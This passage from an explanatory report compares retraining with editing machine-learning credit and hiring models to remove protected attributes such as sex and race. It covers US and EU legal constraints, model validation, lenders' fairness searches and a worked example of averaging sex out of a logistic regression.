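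### Access to the training data

Retraining requires the original records or equally good new ones. An owner with those records and a small model can retrain in seconds, and in Wang and colleagues' tests retraining never lost more accuracy than further training with a penalty. Such an owner needs a reason other than saving time or preserving accuracy to edit the model instead.

Hospitals that wanted race out of their kidney equation could delete the race multiplier immediately, but only the researchers who developed it had the records needed to refit the equation. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor has the same problem. It can only correct the scores or ask the vendor for a new model.

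The records may also lack the protected attribute. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that American lenders generally do not hold borrowers' self-reported race except for mortgages, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Such a lender can retrain without race, because race was never an input to its model. To average race out, it would have to train on the estimates, and their errors would bring back part of the proxy effect.

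### Suspect logic, long lists and strong proxies

Editing a model leaves the rest of it unchanged, including any faults that nobody has found. Amazon could neutralise the word "women's" in its recruiting model but could not be sure that 50,000 other terms were fair. An owner with so little confidence in the rest of a model should retrain it from scratch and reconsider the features and labels.

Editing also gets harder as the number of flagged features grows. To average out one feature with four values, the owner needs four predictions per person. Five such features require 4⁵ = 1,024, and many of those combinations will not appear in the data, so the model has to extrapolate. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, further training with a penalty fell furthest behind retraining on data sets with two or more flagged features. If a third of the inputs have to be removed, there is also less of the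 original decision logic to preserve.

When only one or two features are flagged, the choice depends more on how well the other inputs predict the protected attribute. Retraining without the attribute is the simpler repair if they hardly predict it. If they predict it well, as they do for sex in the Adult dataset, training the model with the attribute and then averaging its predictions over the attribute's values keeps it from relying on proxies instead.

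### Proving that a model does not use the attribute

Sometimes an owner has to prove to an auditor that a model never receives a protected attribute. If the owner deletes the attribute and retrains, the list of inputs is enough to prove this, though it doesn't show whether other inputs act as proxies. A network trained further with a penalty still has the input, so the owner has to change the attribute in many records and confirm that the outputs stay the same, which covers only the records tried. Averaging the model's predictions over every value of the attribute gives a stronger guarantee than this test, because the formula never uses the person's own value. But the attribute is still in the training data, and some lawyers object to that too.

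### American law

Disparate treatment means basing a decision about a person on a protected attribute, and a separate cut-off for each race or sex appears to do that. The CFPB says lenders may not discriminate in their "standards of creditworthiness", and a higher cut-off for men is a different standard. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests.

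The CFPB's April 2026 rule also narrowed the exception that lets lenders run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

Whether a lender may use the attribute only in training is unsettled. In 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, Black and colleagues found that many lenders read the ban on disparate treatment to mean that protected attributes should play no part in building a model. The researchers disagree with that reading, but one interviewee said that regulators had not fully approved many of the methods that would test it. A cautious American lender therefore avoids both averaging out and training against an adversary. Some firms compromise by training many models without the attribute and using it only to choose among them.

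Disparate impact is a separate question. It occurs when a neutral rule has unequal effects without sufficient business justification. The CFPB's rule removing it from credit regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

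Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and many state laws still impose liability for it. Black and colleagues report that courts have consistently found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact too. Borrowers can sue under that Act themselves. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* notes that the October lawsuit against the rule, in a federal court in Massachusetts, is the second.

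For now, an American lender has less reason to fear a federal regulator if a retrained model has unequal effects, but it has as much reason as before to keep race and sex out of the model.

### European law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A European lender therefore needs special permission under those rules to keep ethnicity in its training data, but not to keep sex.

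The 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This is allowed only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and providers must delete the special-category data afterwards. In 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and users of all AI systems, according to a summary by the Council of the EU. The final amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the legal basis for certain bias-detection work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

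The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Parliament and the Council had agreed on both dates during the negotiations, according to A&O Shearman.

Once those duties apply, a repair can trigger a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The 2024 text requires one after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not distinguish between retraining and editing. A provider that described regular retraining in its first assessment may be able to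 retrain without a new one, while an unplanned edit to a single layer could require one.

For a company that bought its model, asking the vendor to retrain it may be safer than editing it in-house, even when the edit is technically easy. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of the provider.

### How lenders look for a fairer model

American lenders have dealt with unequal outcomes for decades, mostly by retraining. When a model disadvantages a protected group, they search for a "less discriminatory alternative", which predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Most of those whom Black and colleagues interviewed named the same main method, drop-one analysis:

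1. Estimate each applicant's race and compare the groups' results under the current model.
2. Remove one input, retrain the model, and measure its performance and the gap again.
3. Put the input back and repeat with the next one.
4. Ask managers whether any of the alternatives performs well enough to adopt.

Drop-one analysis removes one input at a time, so it cannot find inputs that reveal race only in combination. One engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works. Testing every pair in a model with 300 inputs would take 44,850 deletions rather than 300.

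Lenders often end the search at the last step, when they compare the alternatives' performance with the current model's. They commonly measure performance by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who repay. One interviewee described modellers who would reject alternatives scoring 0.48 and 0.49 when their current model scored 0.50. Other firms search thousands of candidate models and accept a 1% to 2% loss in performance.

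Many lenders also forbid model builders to see data on race, and some don't let them see the results of the fairness tests either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Under such a rule, builders can hardly make a targeted edit, so they have to retrain the model repeatedly.

The interviews did not include small lenders or state regulators, and they took place before the CFPB changed its rule. Interviewees said that regulators' examinations prompted this work more than lawsuits did, so lenders may now be doing less of it.

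### Dropping variables compared with automated searches

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), the Stanford economists Blattner and Spiess tested the practice with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre. They used American credit records from 2009 to 2017 to build models that predict default, including a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model with hundreds of inputs. They then asked companies that sell fairness tools to propose less discriminatory versions.

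Two companies recommended dropping the inputs most closely tied to the disparity and retraining. Three other methods searched automatically for a fairer model. The first, which the researchers built, added the gap between groups to the training objective. The second combined this approach with an adversary. The third tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using race, so that a separate team could pick the fairest result.

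For the boosted-tree model, the better of the two dropping strategies narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy. The other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. The automated searches did much better. The table shows approval rates, calculated from the published changes, for the fairest model from each search at the more generous of two cut-offs. The ratio is the minority rate divided by the non-minority rate.

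| Model | Minority approvals | Non-minority approvals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | about 56% | about 78% | 0.72 |
| Automated search A | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Automated search B | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Automated search C | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

These models approved more people who went on to default. Wrongful approvals of minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 percentage points. The figures for wrongful rejections are unreliable, since one search supposedly cut the rate by 23 points from about 20%, which would put it below zero.

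Overall, the automated methods raised the ratio by roughly 0.10 and lowered AUC by about 2.5 points. They produce a series of models with different trade-offs between fairness and AUC. A lender that tolerates no loss of AUC would reject all of them, while one with a limit of 1% to 2% would reject the fairest but could choose a less fair model that loses less AUC.

Dropping inputs failed even though the companies' tools had often identified relevant ones. When Blattner and Spiess reweighted the applicants so that both groups had the same distribution of the three main inputs, the boosted-tree model's ratio rose by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.10 when they used three random inputs. Reweighting also makes the groups more alike in everything that correlates with the three main inputs, whereas deleting those three leaves the correlated inputs in the model, which can use them instead.

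There were exceptions. Some deletions improved the logistic regression, but the researchers had let an automatic procedure choose replacements for the inputs dropped from that model. A deletion also made one company's own model much fairer by the approval ratio, though not by a second measure that does not depend on a cut-off.

All of these methods train a new model, so the study compares ways of retraining and does not test editing. The researchers measured only outcomes, not whether any input's influence had disappeared. Their results give a lender that wants a smaller gap good reason to search automatically, but they are less relevant to a lender that has to stop using sex as an input.

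#### When the applicants change

Blattner and Spiess also tested the repaired models on a different mix of applicants, raising the minority share from about 20% to 30%. This widened the difference in default rates between the groups from 10 to 15 points. All the models became less accurate and less equal, but those from the automated searches kept most of their advantage over the originals. Searching again on the new data changed AUC by less than 1 point and the fairness measures by less than 5 points.

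A change in who applies is therefore a weaker reason to retrain than it seems. But the researchers made this change by resampling, which probably left the relationship between credit record and default risk mostly unchanged. If that relationship changes, for example in a recession, the old weights are wrong for everyone, and no edit aimed at sex or race will correct them.

Lenders already retrain models when performance declines. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees described firms that let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before refitting it, and asked why they would not accept the same loss to reduce discrimination. If a refit is due anyway, removing flagged features at the same time adds little work.

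### What neither route repairs

Retraining and editing both leave the past decisions in the training data unchanged. If an employer's recruiters marked down every applicant with a career break, neither deleting sex from the data nor averaging out its effect in the trained model removes that penalty. The employer has to flag career breaks as unfair too, have people rescore a sample of the applications, or predict an outcome the recruiters did not decide, such as job performance.

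Badly measured inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a repayment score rises by 10 points for each unit of true income, and incomes have the same average and spread in two equally large groups. The lender records income exactly for the first group, but its records for the second contain random errors that vary as much as income itself, perhaps because more people in that group work informally. A linear model trained only on recorded income gives it a weight of about 6.7 instead of 10, and the model's mean squared error is 11 in the first group and 56 in the second.

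The protected attribute was never an input to this model, so it can't be removed. Adding each person's group as an input would allow separate weights of 10 and 5 and cut the first group's error to zero, but the second group's error would still be 50. Only better income records can reduce that error below 50, much as adding a second blood test improved the kidney equations.

### Validating a repaired model

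A bank has to check a changed model before relying on it. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Validation includes checking a model's conceptual soundness and analysing its outcomes, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The new guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

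Under the bulletin, the depth of the checks depends on how much a bank relies on a model and for what, not on whether the model was edited or retrained. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* generally treats models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others. A model that approves loans will usually warrant a thorough review after either repair.

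Editing a model instead of retraining it saves reviewers work only in assessing conceptual soundness, and only if they can see that most of the model is unchanged. If a bank flattens the curve for sex in an additive model, reviewers can confirm that every other curve is identical and reuse their earlier judgements of those curves. They still have to repeat the analysis of outcomes, because approval rates and the best cut-off may have changed.

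Retraining may change any weight, so the reviewers have to examine all of them again. But they know the method and can reuse their tests, and a bank that refits its models regularly has done such reviews before.

A network trained further with a penalty is probably the most work to validate. All its weights may have changed, so the reviewers cannot carry over their old conclusions, and they also have to assess an unfamiliar training method. Treating the result as an edit makes validation easier only if the bank can show low churn and similar attributions.

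Lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so after either repair they also have to confirm that the stated reasons still match the model.

### Choosing a route

| Situation | Better choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data available, weak proxies | Retrain without the feature | How well the other inputs predict the attribute |
| Strong proxies, and the attribute is lawful in training | Train with the attribute and average it out | How many people have each combination of the attribute and its main proxies |
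| No training data, or retraining costs too much | Edit the model or correct its scores | Whether the edit makes the company the legal provider |
| Validated, readable model with one flagged feature | Edit that feature's term | Approval rates and cut-off |
| Many flagged features, or doubts about the rest of the logic | Retrain with reconsidered inputs and labels | Fresh test for unfair features |
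| Relationship between inputs and outcome has changed | Retrain on recent data | Accuracy on the newest cases |
| Attribute barred from model development | Retrain without it | Gaps between groups, and proxies that gained weight |
| Biased labels or poor measurements | Correct the data first | A sample of cases with better labels or measurements |

The European car lender's model put a woman's odds of default 37% below those of an otherwise identical man. The lender has the data, including sex, and the model is a readable logistic regression. If the lender has flagged only sex and trusts the rest of the logic, it should edit the term for sex.

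Being a woman changes the predicted log-odds of default by ln 0.63, or about −0.46. If 40% of applicants are women, the lender replaces this term with 40% of its value, about −0.18, for every applicant. A man's predicted odds of default fall by 17% and a woman's rise by 32%. Applicants of the same sex keep the same ranking relative to each other. The weight on profession does not grow, though it might if the lender deleted sex and refitted the model. The lender then checks its cut-off.

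However, the loans date from 2003 to 2009, and the relationship between these facts and default may well have changed since then. A lender still using the model today should retrain on recent loans with sex included, then average sex out of the new model.

An American lender whose lawyers prohibit the use of sex in model development would have to retrain without it. If the lender's compliance team has data on sex, it could separately fit a version that includes sex to test whether profession has become a proxy for it. If profession has become a proxy, the lender must decide whether to drop profession as well.
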